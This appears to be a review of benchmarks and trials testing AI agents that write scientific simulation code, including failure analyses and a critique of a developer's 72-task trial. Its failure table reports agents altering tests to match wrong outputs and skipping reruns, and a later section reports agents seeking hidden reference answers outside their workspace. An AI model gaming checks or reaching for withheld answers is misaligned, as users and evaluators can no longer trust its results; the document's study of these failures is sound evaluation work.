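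Suppose three of five trials succeed, an average of 60%. There are C(5, 3) = 10 ways to pick three of the five trials. Only two trials failed, so every group of three contains at least one success, and Pass@3 is therefore 100%. Only one of the ten groups contains only successes, so Pass^3 is 10%.

Counting the groups gives the correct answer on average over many repetitions, though the estimate for any single task is still rough. Cubing the average instead gives 0.6³ = 21.6%, but on small samples this method gives answers that are too high on average.

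| Successes in five trials | Average | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Claude Opus 5, running as an agent, scored 96.5% on Pass@3 but 77.1% on Pass^3. It solved 13 of the 17 tasks in every run, and the other four in one, two, two and three runs. Those four tasks add 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 3.4 to the Pass@3 total, bringing it to 16.4 out of 17, but only 0.1 to the Pass^3 total, bringing it to 13.1.

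The higher figure is useful to someone who can check programs independently, because they can run the agent three times and keep a version that passes. Without such a check, a scientist may just end up with three plausible programs that disagree. Pass^3 is closer to what matters for someone who plans to use the same system repeatedly and trust its output.

### When running the code made results worse

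Hamdi and colleagues tested six of the models as agents, in two harnesses. SimpleAgent, which they wrote for the study, lets a model run Python code and submit a program. OpenHands, an open-source harness, adds a terminal, a web browser and files that persist between steps. The table compares each model's successes on each task as an agent with its successes when it was allowed only one response.

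| Change over five trials | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Solved for the first time | 10 | 9 |
| Solved more often | 31 | 22 |
| No change | 49 | 53 |
| Solved less often | 11 | 13 |
| No longer solved at all | 1 | 5 |
| Total model–task pairs | 102 | 102 |

Running code helped more often than it hurt. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most, rising from 32.9% to 65.9% correct in SimpleAgent without getting worse on any task. In OpenHands, it reached only 44.7%.

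Some of the losses occurred because agents ran out of tokens or time, which happened in 83 of 510 OpenHands runs and 9 of 510 SimpleAgent runs. Kimi K3, for example, solved one of the tearing-surface tasks in all five single-response attempts, but in OpenHands it used up its token allowance every time and submitted nothing that could be scored.

More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Luna went from five successes to none in OpenHands on a task about a vibrating solid, although it finished every run and submitted a program. Many of the smaller changes in the table are differences of one trial and could be due to chance, but a fall from five to zero is harder to explain that way.

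More chances to revise did not always make a model more consistent either. SimpleAgent raised Luna's Pass@3 from 70.6% to 80.6%, but its Pass^3 went from 38.8% to 38.2%. The highest Pass^3 for any of the six models in either harness was 78.8%, for Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands. Fable, which was not among the six, reached 79.4% by writing each program once.

### How the agents' own checks failed

Across both harnesses, the agents submitted 926 programs that Hamdi and colleagues could score, and 249 of them (27%) were wrong. The agent had made some check of its own in all 249 runs. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the failures into six types, and a single run could show several.

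| Type of failure | Runs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests cover too little | 182 | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a cube lined up with the axes. The program failed on a distorted mesh. |
| Only general consistency checks | 175 | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 relied on checks such as whether a matrix was symmetric. Its program also failed on a distorted mesh. |
| Tests share the code's error | 71 | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results. |
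| Tests altered to fit the output | 30 | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong one. |
| Code changed after testing | 15 | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna made a late change and did not rerun its tests. The new version gave a negative value for accumulated plastic strain. |
| Tests too loose | 11 | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would have passed. |

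In 137 runs, the tests covered too little and the checks were purely general. A cube aligned with the axes is an easy test case because many terms in the geometry calculation are zero, so mistakes in those terms have no effect. Testing with Couette flow doesn't reveal a wrong viscosity for much the same reason.

Claude Opus 5 had the fewest failures of the six models, and in 7 of its 19 failures the tests and the code shared an error. Altering tests varied more between models: Kimi K3 did so in 10 of its 37 failures and GPT-5.6 Sol in none of its 26. Changing a test is not always wrong, because when a test and a program disagree, either could contain the mistake. An agent with no outside answer to check against has to decide which one to trust.

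Three language models read each of the 249 runs and labelled the types of failure, but they chose identical sets of labels for only 104. A fourth model decided the rest. Agreement among the three ranged from 0.55 to 0.88 depending on the type of failure, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People had read more than 20 of the runs to help define the types, but comparing the models' labels cannot reveal a mistake that all the models make.

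Hindsight is probably a bigger problem. The judges saw the reference program and knew which inputs had exposed the error, so tests that missed it would nearly always seem too narrow to them. The analysis also left out the successful runs. If agents with correct programs tested just as narrowly, narrow testing would not explain why the others failed. The percentages are therefore better evidence of what these failures looked like than of what caused them.

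### A separate tester

Because of these failures, Hamdi and colleagues tried assigning the testing to a second agent. The coder writes a program and can run it up to three times before handing over a version. The tester receives the task description and a compiled program, which it can run without seeing the source code. It writes its own tests, keeps them for later versions and sends comments to the coder. Only the tester can approve the final submission.

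One run on a rubber-like material shows how this can help. Fable, as the coder, wrote a program that matched a known solution to about 11 decimal places. Astra, as the tester, tried other loads and meshes and found errors. Fable's first correction reduced failed tests from seven to four out of 15. Astra then moved every point on the boundary by the same amount. The inside of the material should have moved with the boundary but did not, and Fable traced the problem to a wrong derivative. Fable's third version passed all 27 of Astra's checks and then the comparison with the hidden reference answer.

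When Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it, the pair scored 97.6% on Pass@3 and 88.8% on Pass^3, the highest scores in the study. With the roles reversed, Pass^3 was 84.7%. Surprisingly, the better arrangement gave each model the job at which it had scored lower than the other in the single-response tests. The two arrangements differed by only four correct programs out of 85, so this could easily be chance.

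Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, and there are two good reasons to treat it that way. First, they did not run Astra or Fable alone in an agent harness, so some of the improvement over their single-response Pass^3 scores (68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable) may come from being able to run code and try again. Second, they designed the arrangement after studying failures on the same 17 tasks. A fairer comparison would give a single agent the same amount of computing and use new tasks.

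The tester approved 16 wrong programs across the two arrangements. Six came from the better arrangement, all on the two Specht tasks that had already caused Fable trouble. A second model can catch the first one's mistakes, but it may not help much with tasks that both find difficult. Since both agents read the same description, they can also misunderstand it in the same way.

### Right answers and poor reasoning

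Benchmarks with hidden answers score an agent's result but not how the agent reached it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined both in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight fields. The tasks included simulating molecules, planning chemical syntheses and identifying unknown ions in a simulated laboratory. For a sample of runs, they labelled the steps in the transcript as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and recorded how the steps were connected.

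In 68% of the transcripts, an agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. In only 26%, it revised a belief because the evidence contradicted it, though an agent that meets no contradictory evidence has no such revision to make. In 7%, several independent tests supported the same hypothesis.

These habits seem similar to the self-checking failures in the finite element study, but their connection to wrong answers is less clear. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of transcripts, on tasks that mainly required following a known procedure, where they did best. They ignored it in 60% of transcripts on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, where they did worse. Some of the unused results may not have mattered. Still, Ríos-García and colleagues make a fair point that a correct answer reached by ignoring evidence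 gives little reason to expect a correct answer to the next problem.

The agents also did poorly here when they had to succeed on every repeated trial. For identifying ions and for working out molecular structures from spectra, Pass^k fell below 5% once *k* reached four to six. Even a system that is right half the time, independently on each attempt, has only about a 3% chance of being right five times in a row.

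The choice of harness can strongly affect success. Hamdi and colleagues compared harnesses with different tools and rules, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 65.9% in one and 44.7% in the other. The expert knowledge and structure built into Paimon also made a large difference. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the harness hardly matters, because in their statistical model it accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for reasoning ability. But their two harnesses were simple and differed only in the format the model used to call its tools, so the 1.5% figure is best read as a result about those two.

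The study used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are much older than the best models in the finite element study, so the rates it found may not apply to current systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the transcripts, including its own. On a sample of 25, its labels matched human labels 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with one another.

### Keeping the answers hidden

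In early OpenHands runs, some agents tried to find the reference programs outside their workspace. Hamdi and colleagues then put the agents in an isolated container that blocked access to those files, but the agents could still use the internet. Agents used the browser in 30 of the 510 runs, and some downloaded material through the terminal, including the public code of the earlier benchmark.

That code contained the older tasks, which could still be useful as examples. Any advantage was probably small overall, because SimpleAgent had no internet access and beat OpenHands on Pass@3 for five of the six models. Still, a benchmark for agents has to keep its answers out of reach of software that can search for them.

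Models may also have seen some of the answers to the benchmark by Xia and colleagues in training, because its reference functions came from code that scientists had already published alongside their papers.

### What an exact description leaves out

Automatic scoring works only if the task description allows just one correct output. For one task about a vibrating solid, Hamdi and colleagues specify the order of the mesh points, how to distribute the mass and the default time-step settings. They also specify that row *i* of the output, counting from zero, must hold the positions at time (*i* + 1)Δt. A scientist who wanted to know how a machine part vibrates would mention almost none of these details.

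Fable's 87.1% therefore measures how often it turned an exact description into a correct program. In real use, many of the errors may come earlier, when a model has to turn a plain-language request into the right equations. The models that Song and colleagues tested often went wrong at that step.

Making the descriptions vaguer would not fix this by itself. Unstated conventions were the largest group of defects in SciCode because two correct programs can make different choices and produce different numbers. If a request leaves those choices open, someone who knows the scientific problem has to decide which are reasonable.

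## A blinded trial on 72 tasks from outside scientists

Yang ran the 72-task trial in early 2026 to test a system that turns a plain-language request into a simulation. The tasks came from working scientists, who had already solved them and could tell whether a new answer was right. Yang is the only author of the preprint reporting the trial and the sole founder of NextGen PlatformAI, which develops the system. Yang acknowledges this in the preprint as a "significant conflict of interest".

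The full system gave a correct answer with an error bound on 64 of the 72 tasks (89%). Without its mathematical checker, which Yang calls the Judge, it succeeded on 38 (53%).

### How the system works

A language model called the Plan Agent turns the scientist's request into a six-part specification. The Judge checks this specification before any code runs. Another language model, the Execute Agent, then writes and runs the solver, and the Judge audits the output. Yang describes the Judge's checks as deterministic, meaning the same specification always gets the same verdict, so the Judge is not itself a language model.

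The Judge makes five checks before a run:

| Check | What it tests | A simple example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensional consistency | Whether the units match | An equation adds a speed to a temperature |
| Boundary and starting conditions | Whether they are complete and compatible | A heat problem has no starting temperatures |
| Well-posedness | Whether the problem has one stable solution and the method suits it | The time step is too long for the solver |
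| Classification | Whether the specification describes the right type of problem | A vibrating plate appears as a problem without time |
| Cost | Whether the computer can reach the required accuracy | The grid needs more memory than is available |

If a specification fails a check, the system either redesigns it, up to three times, or rejects the task and reports which mathematical condition the problem violates.

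The audit calculates the finished solution's residuals, checks conserved totals such as mass, and looks for signs of trouble such as negative concentrations or a loss of symmetry. A result that fails can go back to the Execute Agent for refinement or to an expert for review. The Judge took 12% of the running time on average. Yang estimates that a person would need two to four hours per problem to do the mathematical checks by hand, but did not test this.

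All five pre-run checks are based on the specification, not the scientist's own words, so the halved diffusivity in the heat example would pass them all.

### A combustion problem, step by step

One of the 12 problems that Yang used to develop the Judge is to calculate how long a hot mixture of fuel and air takes to ignite. This is the stiff system of 53 chemical species mentioned earlier, and its reactions come from GRI-Mech 3.0, a standard model of natural gas combustion. The specification must include the reaction equations, the starting temperature and pressure, the proportion of fuel to air, and the quantity to compute (the delay before ignition). An answer counts as correct if it is within 10%.

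In a run with GPT-4-Turbo, the Plan Agent's specification also named explicit Euler as the solver. (This is a little odd, because Yang presents the specification format as independent of any solver.) The timescales differ by a factor of about 10¹⁰, so explicit Euler would need around five billion steps to stay stable over the slowest one. The Judge rejected the plan and sent it back for redesign.

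The redesigned plan used LSODA, a solver that can handle stiff equations, but allowed it too much error, so the resulting ignition delay was 18% off. Yang counts this run as neither correct nor bounded, and attributes the failure to the language model rather than the Judge. Rejecting a bad method doesn't ensure that the next one will be set up well.

The system did better with its default model, Claude. It switched from an explicit solver to backward differentiation formulas, a family of implicit methods. Over 15 combinations of temperature and pressure, the ignition delays it computed were 4.8% to 9.2% off the measured values, compared with 2.6% to 5.8% for an expert's. Because the comparison is with measurements, these errors reflect any flaws in the chemical model as well as errors in solving it.

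### Who chose the tasks, and who could see them

Twelve scientists from 12 institutions in nine countries each submitted six problems from their own research, which they had already solved with the specialist tools of their fields. They supplied their results as expert baselines and reported how long they remembered spending on the setup. None had previously been involved with the system or the company.

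A coordinator from outside the company collected all 72 problems before the system ran on any of them. The coordinator sorted them by difficulty into 18 textbook, 30 standard and 24 frontier problems. Yang fixed the protocol on 15 December 2025 and began the runs on 8 January 2026. The protocol covered the success criteria, the Judge's checking procedure and the definition of a correct answer. Yang did not publicly register the protocol before the runs, but submitted a registration afterwards with the dates.

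Yang calls the tasks "blinded", a word that needs explaining even in medicine. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* describes a survey in which researchers gave 15 meanings for "double-blind". Under medical reporting guidelines, authors should now drop such terms and state who did not know what.

The coordinator blinded the developer, Yang, by holding the tasks back until the runs, which should have kept Yang from tuning the system to them. The scientists who graded the results were not blinded, because they compared the system's results with their own and could tell which was which. This could have affected any judgement about whether a solution looked physically reasonable.

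It is unclear which language model was used. The preprint's methods section names Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its supplement names a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. Neither fits the dates easily. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was released on 17 February 2026, almost six weeks after the first run, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet version stopped working on Anthropic's own platforms on 28 October 2025, before the first run, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

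Some cloud providers set their own retirement dates, so Yang may have used the older model through one of them. Or the model may have changed partway through the trial. Yang says the public archive includes complete logs of the models' responses, which should settle the question.

### The 72 outcomes

| Outcome | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with an error bound and no quality flag | 58 | 80.6% |
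| Correct, with an error bound, but flagged for quality | 6 | 8.3% |
| Rejected as ill-posed | 3 | 4.2% |
| Rejected because the request was ambiguous | 2 | 2.8% |
| Ran out of memory | 2 | 2.8% |
| Wrong answer | 1 | 1.4% |

The headline figure of 64 successes is the sum of the first two rows. Consultation resolved five of the six quality flags, and Yang counts the sixth as a persistent false alarm.

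Yang thinks it was right to reject the three ill-posed problems, since the alternative might have been a plausible wrong answer, but the scientists had evidently found some way to solve them. The two ambiguous requests were fixable. Two other tasks needed more than 64 gigabytes of memory, which the cost check should ideally have flagged beforehand.

The wrong answer came after three redesigns, on a problem near the edge of the simulability class, where the error bound stops being useful. Yang calls this edge the "scientific event horizon".

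On the 58 tasks in the first row, the system's median quality was 94% of the expert baseline, and the middle half of the results fell between 89% and 98%. It did best on imaging, with a median of 97%, and worst on random sampling problems, with a median of 88%. The lowest single result was 72%, for a turbulence simulation in which the expert had used a custom scheme that adapts to the flow. Yang accepts that a specialist with established software would solve any single well-defined equation more accurately, and recommends the system for quick first answers in fields where the user lacks numerical expertise.

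The speed advantage is much larger. The median setup time was 11 minutes, compared with the three days the experts reported. Yang describes this as 390 times faster, but that ratio counts three days as 72 hours of work. With eight-hour working days, it would be about 130, which is still a big difference if the experts remembered their setup times correctly.

### What the Judge added

Yang also ran the 72 tasks without the Judge. The table shows the number of successes at each level of difficulty.

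| Difficulty | With the Judge | Without the Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 18 of 18 (100%) | 14 of 18 (78%) | 22 points |
| Standard | 27 of 30 (90%) | 17 of 30 (57%) | 33 points |
| Frontier | 19 of 24 (79%) | 7 of 24 (29%) | 50 points |
| All tasks | 64 of 72 (89%) | 38 of 72 (53%) | 36 points |

The Judge made the most difference on the hardest problems. For comparison, GPT-4 with a structured specification solved 31 of the 72 tasks. Physics-informed neural networks, which are trained to satisfy the equations, solved 19.

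The Judge can increase the number of correct answers because a rejected plan gets another attempt. A checker that only blocked bad results could make the system safer, but it could not produce more correct answers. The 26 additional successes therefore reflect both the extra attempts and the checks that triggered them.

To find out which checks mattered, Yang removed them one at a time:

| Part removed | Correct, out of 72 | Correct and passed on quality |
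|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 | 58 |
| Well-posedness check | 50 | 44 |
| Boundary and starting conditions check | 56 | 48 |
| Dimensional consistency check | 60 | 52 |
| Classification check | 62 | 56 |
| Cost check | 64 | 54 |
| Audit after the run | 64 | 52 |
| Whole Judge | 38 | 28 |

The well-posedness check contributed the most. Removing it led to 14 fewer correct answers, more than half of the 26 lost when the whole Judge was removed. The check covers both the problem and the solver, so it can catch an unstable method such as the one in the combustion example.

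The checks also seem to overlap very little. The losses from removing each part on its own add up to 28 tasks, slightly more than the 26 lost when everything is removed. If two checks caught the same faults, the sum would be much smaller, because removing one would leave the other to catch them. The sum can exceed 26 because some tasks may depend on more than one check.

Removing the audit did not change the number of correct answers, but six fewer solutions passed on quality. An answer can be close to the reference on average and still have a physical defect, such as a ripple that should not be there.

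### Fifty inputs designed to cause trouble

Yang also designed 50 adversarial inputs to find the system's limits. Twenty were vague or incomplete. One was "Solve the wave equation", with no region, boundary conditions or starting state. Another gave *k* = 0.1 for a diffusion problem without specifying whether *k* was a conductivity or a rate.

The Plan Agent wrote incorrect equations for four of these 20. The Judge stopped all four because of mismatched units or physically impossible values. Three were correct after a redesign, and the fourth needed a person to clarify the request. Elsewhere in the preprint, Yang says the Judge catches 75% of such errors, apparently counting only the three that the system corrected without help.

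It's hard to say what "correct" means for some of these inputs. The system can only solve "the wave equation" by inventing the missing details. A correct answer is then a proper solution for one reasonable set of details, which might not be the set the person had in mind.

Another 20 inputs had subtler mathematical faults. The Judge correctly rejected a heat problem with no starting state and a request to predict which slit a single photon would pass through. But it wrongly accepted two problems with condition numbers above 10¹². The condition number is the largest factor by which a calculation can magnify relative errors in its data. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers to about one part in 10¹⁶, so a condition number of 10¹² can leave only about four reliable digits.

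The Execute Agent caught one of the two after solving it. The other involved a material that barely compresses. The simulation made it far too stiff, an error engineers call locking, and the audit flagged the result.

The last ten inputs could easily lead to solutions with a small average error that were still physically wrong. In one, a chemical reaction front produced negative concentrations. In another, the solver smoothed over a shock wave. The audit caught seven of the ten.

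### From 42% to 1.5%

Yang pooled the 72 tasks with the 12 development problems and the 50 adversarial inputs, 134 cases in all, to calculate an overall rate of silent failures. Without the Judge, 56 cases (42%) ended in a wrong answer with no warning. The five checks before the run reduced this to 8 cases (6%), and the audit reduced it to 2 (1.5%).

Those two are the buckling problem and the fluid flow problem near bifurcations, both from the last ten adversarial inputs. Yang's supplement lists a third miss in that group, and including it would raise the rate to 3 in 134, or 2.2%. The original two also don't include the wrong answer from the 72-task trial, so it must have been counted as a failure that the system reported.

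The 12 development problems are the easiest part of the mixture, because Yang designed the Judge's checks around them. The full system solved all 12, while the system without the Judge solved 7. Three researchers at US universities repeated this part on their own computers and also got bounded errors on all 12. But they started from finished specifications, so they did not test how well the Plan Agent translates a scientist's request.

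Yang proposes three ways to detect a nearby bifurcation, but has not yet implemented them. The first is to change a parameter by 5%, solve the problem again and flag it if the solution changes by more than half. This probably would not have caught the buckling failure, because a solver that returns a straight column at one load is likely to do the same at a slightly different load. The second is to disturb the starting or boundary conditions slightly, solve five versions and compare them. This seems more promising for buckling, since a small sideways push makes a column bend. The third is to estimate whether small disturbances to the solution would grow.

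*Designing Any Imaging System from Natural Language* (Yang, 2026) tested a version of the Judge for imaging systems on 75 valid and 75 ill-posed inputs. This Judge classified 144 of the 150 correctly (96%). It accepted three inputs with values 1% to 5% outside the permitted limits and rejected three valid ones because a stability check was too strict. It has its own rules for imaging, so its accuracy may not carry over to the broader problems in the 72-task trial.

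### Five more scientists

Yang also invited five other scientists to each pose a problem in any form they liked. The system produced an answer with an error bound for each problem, and the scientists judged four of the answers correct. Those four were about seismic waves in layered soil, a drug spreading through a tumour, gas falling onto a compact star or black hole, and a mixture separating into its components.

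The fifth problem, from a chemical engineer, concerned a reactor packed with solid particles. The system's values for how fast material moves between the fluid and the particles differed from the engineer's by up to 20%. The system had used a standard empirical formula instead of calculating the thin layer of fluid next to each surface, and the error bound does not cover that choice of model.

Something similar happened with the falling gas. The answer matched the known formula to within 0.3% but left out the effects of relativity, which the request had not mentioned. The astrophysicist accepted it, though another might have expected the system to account for those effects because they can matter near a compact object.

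### Two hundred chest scans

The largest single experiment used 200 cases of computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs a slice through the body from X-ray measurements at many angles. Yang scored each reconstruction by its peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(peak² / mean squared error)

Here "peak" is the largest possible pixel value, and a higher score means a more accurate image. The system averaged 31.7 decibels and the expert method 32.1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.2 to 0.6 decibels. The audit flagged nothing.

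Yang reports this as 99% of expert quality, dividing one decibel figure by the other. Because decibels are logarithmic, this percentage makes differences look small. A gap of 0.4 decibels means the mean squared error is about 10% larger. An image with ten times the expert's squared error would score 22.1 decibels and still have 69% of expert quality by this measure.

Yang calls this test "clinical CT", but the X-ray measurements are simulated. Leuschner, Schmidt and colleagues took existing chest images from various scanner models and calculated the measurements a low-dose scan would produce (*LoDoPaB-CT, a benchmark dataset for low-dose computed tomography reconstruction*, 2021). They simulated the measurements at a higher resolution than the final images, so that a method could not do well just by reversing the same calculation.

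Simulated measurements are useful for scoring because the original image serves as a reference solution, whereas nobody knows exactly what a perfect reconstruction of a real patient would look like. But the simulated scans use a simple two-dimensional arrangement, while modern scanners commonly move around the body in a spiral. Leuschner and colleagues caution that results from their dataset do not transfer directly to spiral scans.

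CT reconstruction is also a poor test of the Judge. It was one of the 12 development problems, and the system got it right there even without the Judge. Claude Opus also got it right without a specification.

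## What the 72-task trial can and cannot show

The 89% success rate is better evidence than a developer's own examples could provide, because outsiders chose the tasks. Yang anticipates several objections to the trial and answers some more convincingly than others.

### Which tasks count as successes

The same 72 outcomes support at least five success rates.

| Definition of success | Tasks | Rate |
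|---|---|---|
| Correct, with an error bound and no quality flag | 58 of 72 | 80.6% |
| Correct, with an error bound | 64 of 72 | 88.9% |
| The same, plus the three rejections of ill-posed problems | 67 of 72 | 93.1% |
| Correct, among the tasks that the Judge accepted | 64 of 67 | 95.5% |
| Correct, among the tasks that produced an answer | 64 of 65 | 98.5% |

Yang's headline uses the second row, which seems fair because it is roughly the chance that a scientist who sends in a problem gets a correct answer. The first row suits someone who also cares about physical defects. The third row is harder to defend, because the scientists had already solved the three problems that the Judge rejected.

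The last two rows show how far to trust an answer when the system gives one. Both figures look very good, but a system could improve them by rejecting every difficult task.

### Six tasks from each scientist

Yang gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 95% for the headline rate. The calculation treats the 72 tasks as independent, but they came in groups of six. One scientist wrote each group, probably drawing on one field and one set of methods, and graded all six answers. If the system can handle one of a scientist's problems, it can probably handle the next.

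Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of tasks per scientist and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks from the same scientist. With *m* = 6 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2, so the 72 tasks provide as much information as 36 independent ones. The interval widens to about 74–97%.

The 0.2 figure is only an illustration, because Yang does not report the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 would leave the equivalent of about 21 tasks. It could also be close to zero, for example if every scientist sent a similar mixture of easy and hard problems.

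Collecting more tasks from the same people would not help much. With ρ = 0.2, even an unlimited number of tasks from 12 scientists would give no more information than 12/0.2 = 60 independent tasks.

Methods for handling grouped tasks already exist. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that allow for clusters. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters. For this trial, resampling would mean drawing 12 scientists at random with replacement, keeping all six tasks from each, recalculating the success rate and repeating the process many times.

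Twelve clusters may be too few for either approach to work well. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated data with clustered questions. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

None of these methods can correct for how the scientists came to take part. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards institute NIST, warns that benchmark analyses often rest on unstated assumptions and confuse different notions of performance. The success rate on these 72 tasks is known exactly. The interval describes the rate on similar tasks, and it's unclear how much of science those tasks represent.

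### How solid the Judge's contribution is

The comparison with and without the Judge (64 successes against 38) is on firmer ground, because both versions faced the same tasks.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks only one of the two versions solved. Yang's totals set an upper limit on that number but don't give it exactly. The full system failed on 8 tasks, so the version without the Judge can have solved at most 8 that the full system didn't. In that worst case, only the full system solved 34 tasks and only the other version solved 8. If the Judge made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7 times in 100,000.

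This calculation again assumes independent tasks. A design effect of 2 raises the probability to about 0.5%, so the gain is very unlikely to be luck unless outcomes within each scientist's group are much more alike than that design effect implies.

The evidence for the individual checks is weaker. Removing the check on units led to four fewer successes, and removing the classification check led to two fewer. Even if no task succeeded only without the check, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 4–0 one time in eight, and one as uneven as 2–0 half the time. Yang ran each version three times, but repeating the same tasks does not enlarge the sample of tasks.

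Yang also says that the Judge becomes more valuable as problems get harder, because the gain rises from 22 percentage points on textbook problems to 50 on frontier problems. But the textbook problems left less room for improvement, since the version without the Judge failed only four of them. If the Judge never turned a success into a failure, the share of failures it rescued fell as the problems got harder, from all 4 on textbook problems to 10 of 13 on standard ones and 12 of 17 on frontier ones.

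It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the extra attempts that follow a rejection. A language model might have fixed some of its mistakes if someone had just asked it to try again. A tester could separate this effect from the Judge's by giving the version without the Judge the same number of attempts and a generic instruction to look for errors.

The checks are standard, and a trained numerical analyst could apply them by hand. Yang concedes that the lack of such an analyst in the trial is a limitation and plans a follow-up study. The preprint estimates that an analyst would be about as reliable as the system, and that the system would be 10 to 20 times faster, not hundreds of times faster. The lower figure is probably more useful to a scientist who already has a language model to write the code and wants someone to check it.

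### Percentages of expert quality

Yang summarises several results as a percentage of expert quality, but calculates the percentage in ways that are hard to compare.

The 99% figure for the chest scans is a ratio of decibels, which makes an increase of about 10% in the mean squared error look small. The distortion is greater in a test on five seismic models, in which the system reconstructs underground layers from simulated sound waves. The system averaged 25.8 decibels and the expert 27.3, which Yang reports as 95%. If these decibels also measure squared error, the 1.5-decibel gap means the system's error was 41% larger (10^0.15 = 1.41). On the same assumption, its error was 62% larger for the model with a salt dome, where the ratio is 92%.

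A ratio of decibels also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If an analyst set the largest possible image value ten times higher, every score would rise by 20 decibels, and the seismic ratio would go from 95% to 97% without any change in the images.

For the combustion problem, Yang reports an average error of 6.3% for the system and 3.8% for the expert, so the system's error was about two-thirds larger. Yang lists this result as 94% quality, which seems to be 100 minus 6.3 and so does not account for the expert's error.

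The trial's median of 94% covers only the 58 tasks that passed on both accuracy and quality. If the other 14 count as worse than all of these, the median for all 72 tasks falls to roughly 91%. The drop is small, but a median over only the successful tasks cannot show how the system does on a typical request.

Yang describes only the chest-scan experiment as large enough for firm statistics. Both methods reconstructed the same 200 scans, so it makes sense to compare the methods scan by scan. The reported interval of 0.2 to 0.6 decibels is about as wide as we would expect if the calculation ignored this pairing. A paired analysis, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends for comparing two models, would probably narrow the interval.

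### Scientists grading against their own answers

The scientists had already solved every problem, so the trial had a reference answer for each one. But this also means that an expert with existing tools could finish every task, and the results therefore provide little evidence about unsolved problems. If a scientist had published a solution, it may have been in the language model's training data, which the coordinator could not prevent by keeping the tasks from Yang.

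Each scientist then judged the system against their own answer. If that answer contained an error, the scientist could reject a correct result or accept one with the same error. A second specialist would have caught some of these cases.

The graders could also tell which answer was the system's. As a safeguard, Yang fixed the definition of a correct answer before the first run. This works well when the definition is a numerical tolerance, but less well for the quality flags, since consultation settled five of the six.

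Evaluators can grade complex work blind. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists graded interview transcripts without knowing which model or experimental condition had produced them. The researchers first removed formatting marks and length data that might have revealed the source. They also excluded evaluators who had published on AI in psychiatry in the previous two years, to reduce the effect of expectations. A coordinator could prepare simulation results similarly, by putting every answer into one format and mixing the system's results with those of other specialists.

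The late registration is a smaller problem. The coordinator received the protocol before the runs, but readers have to take the coordinator's word that it did not change afterwards. They could have checked this themselves if the protocol had been registered publicly before the runs.

*SciResearch-Eval* (2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the US, instead tests whether agents detect that their simulator is missing some physics. The researchers know the exact answers because they built the simulated world. They released their preregistrations, graders and data, and declared no competing interests. Most agents at default settings confidently reported wrong physical properties, though GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 got them right.

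This design removes any doubt about the reference answers, but because the evaluators made up the problems, the test does not show whether an agent can handle what a working scientist would ask. The 72-task trial does test agents on such requests, but it leaves some doubt about the reference answers.

### The author's financial stake

Yang's company offers the core software free and charges for a hosted version, according to its website, Physics World Model. Yang would therefore profit if the system did well.

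The preprint lists four safeguards: the outside coordinator, the 12 scientists, the three researchers who repeated the development problems, and a public archive of code and data. Yang says these "reduce but do not eliminate" the conflict. The first two matter most because they meant that Yang neither chose the tasks nor did the grading. However, the preprint doesn't name the coordinator or the scientists, so nobody else can yet ask the scientists how they graded. It says the scientists will be named, with their consent, in the published version.

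The repeat runs covered only the 12 development problems, so they offer less protection than they may seem to. According to Physics World Model, no single person can certify a result on the platform, and results must first be independently reproduced. The runs Yang describes would not meet that standard for the 72 tasks.

The website also labels combustion "Experimental". In one place, Yang's supplement calls combustion one of three "deeply validated" fields, but the main text describes the combustion and seismic tests as feasibility demonstrations.

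### Numbers that do not match

The paper is unclear about which language models ran the trial and the backup tests. According to the main text, Yang ran the backup tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, but the supplement lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus from its own platforms on 5 January 2026, three days before the first run.

The Judge's value depends on how often the model makes mistakes without it. If the model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was far weaker than the best models available by late 2026. A stronger model would probably leave fewer mistakes for the Judge to catch, though those might be harder to detect.

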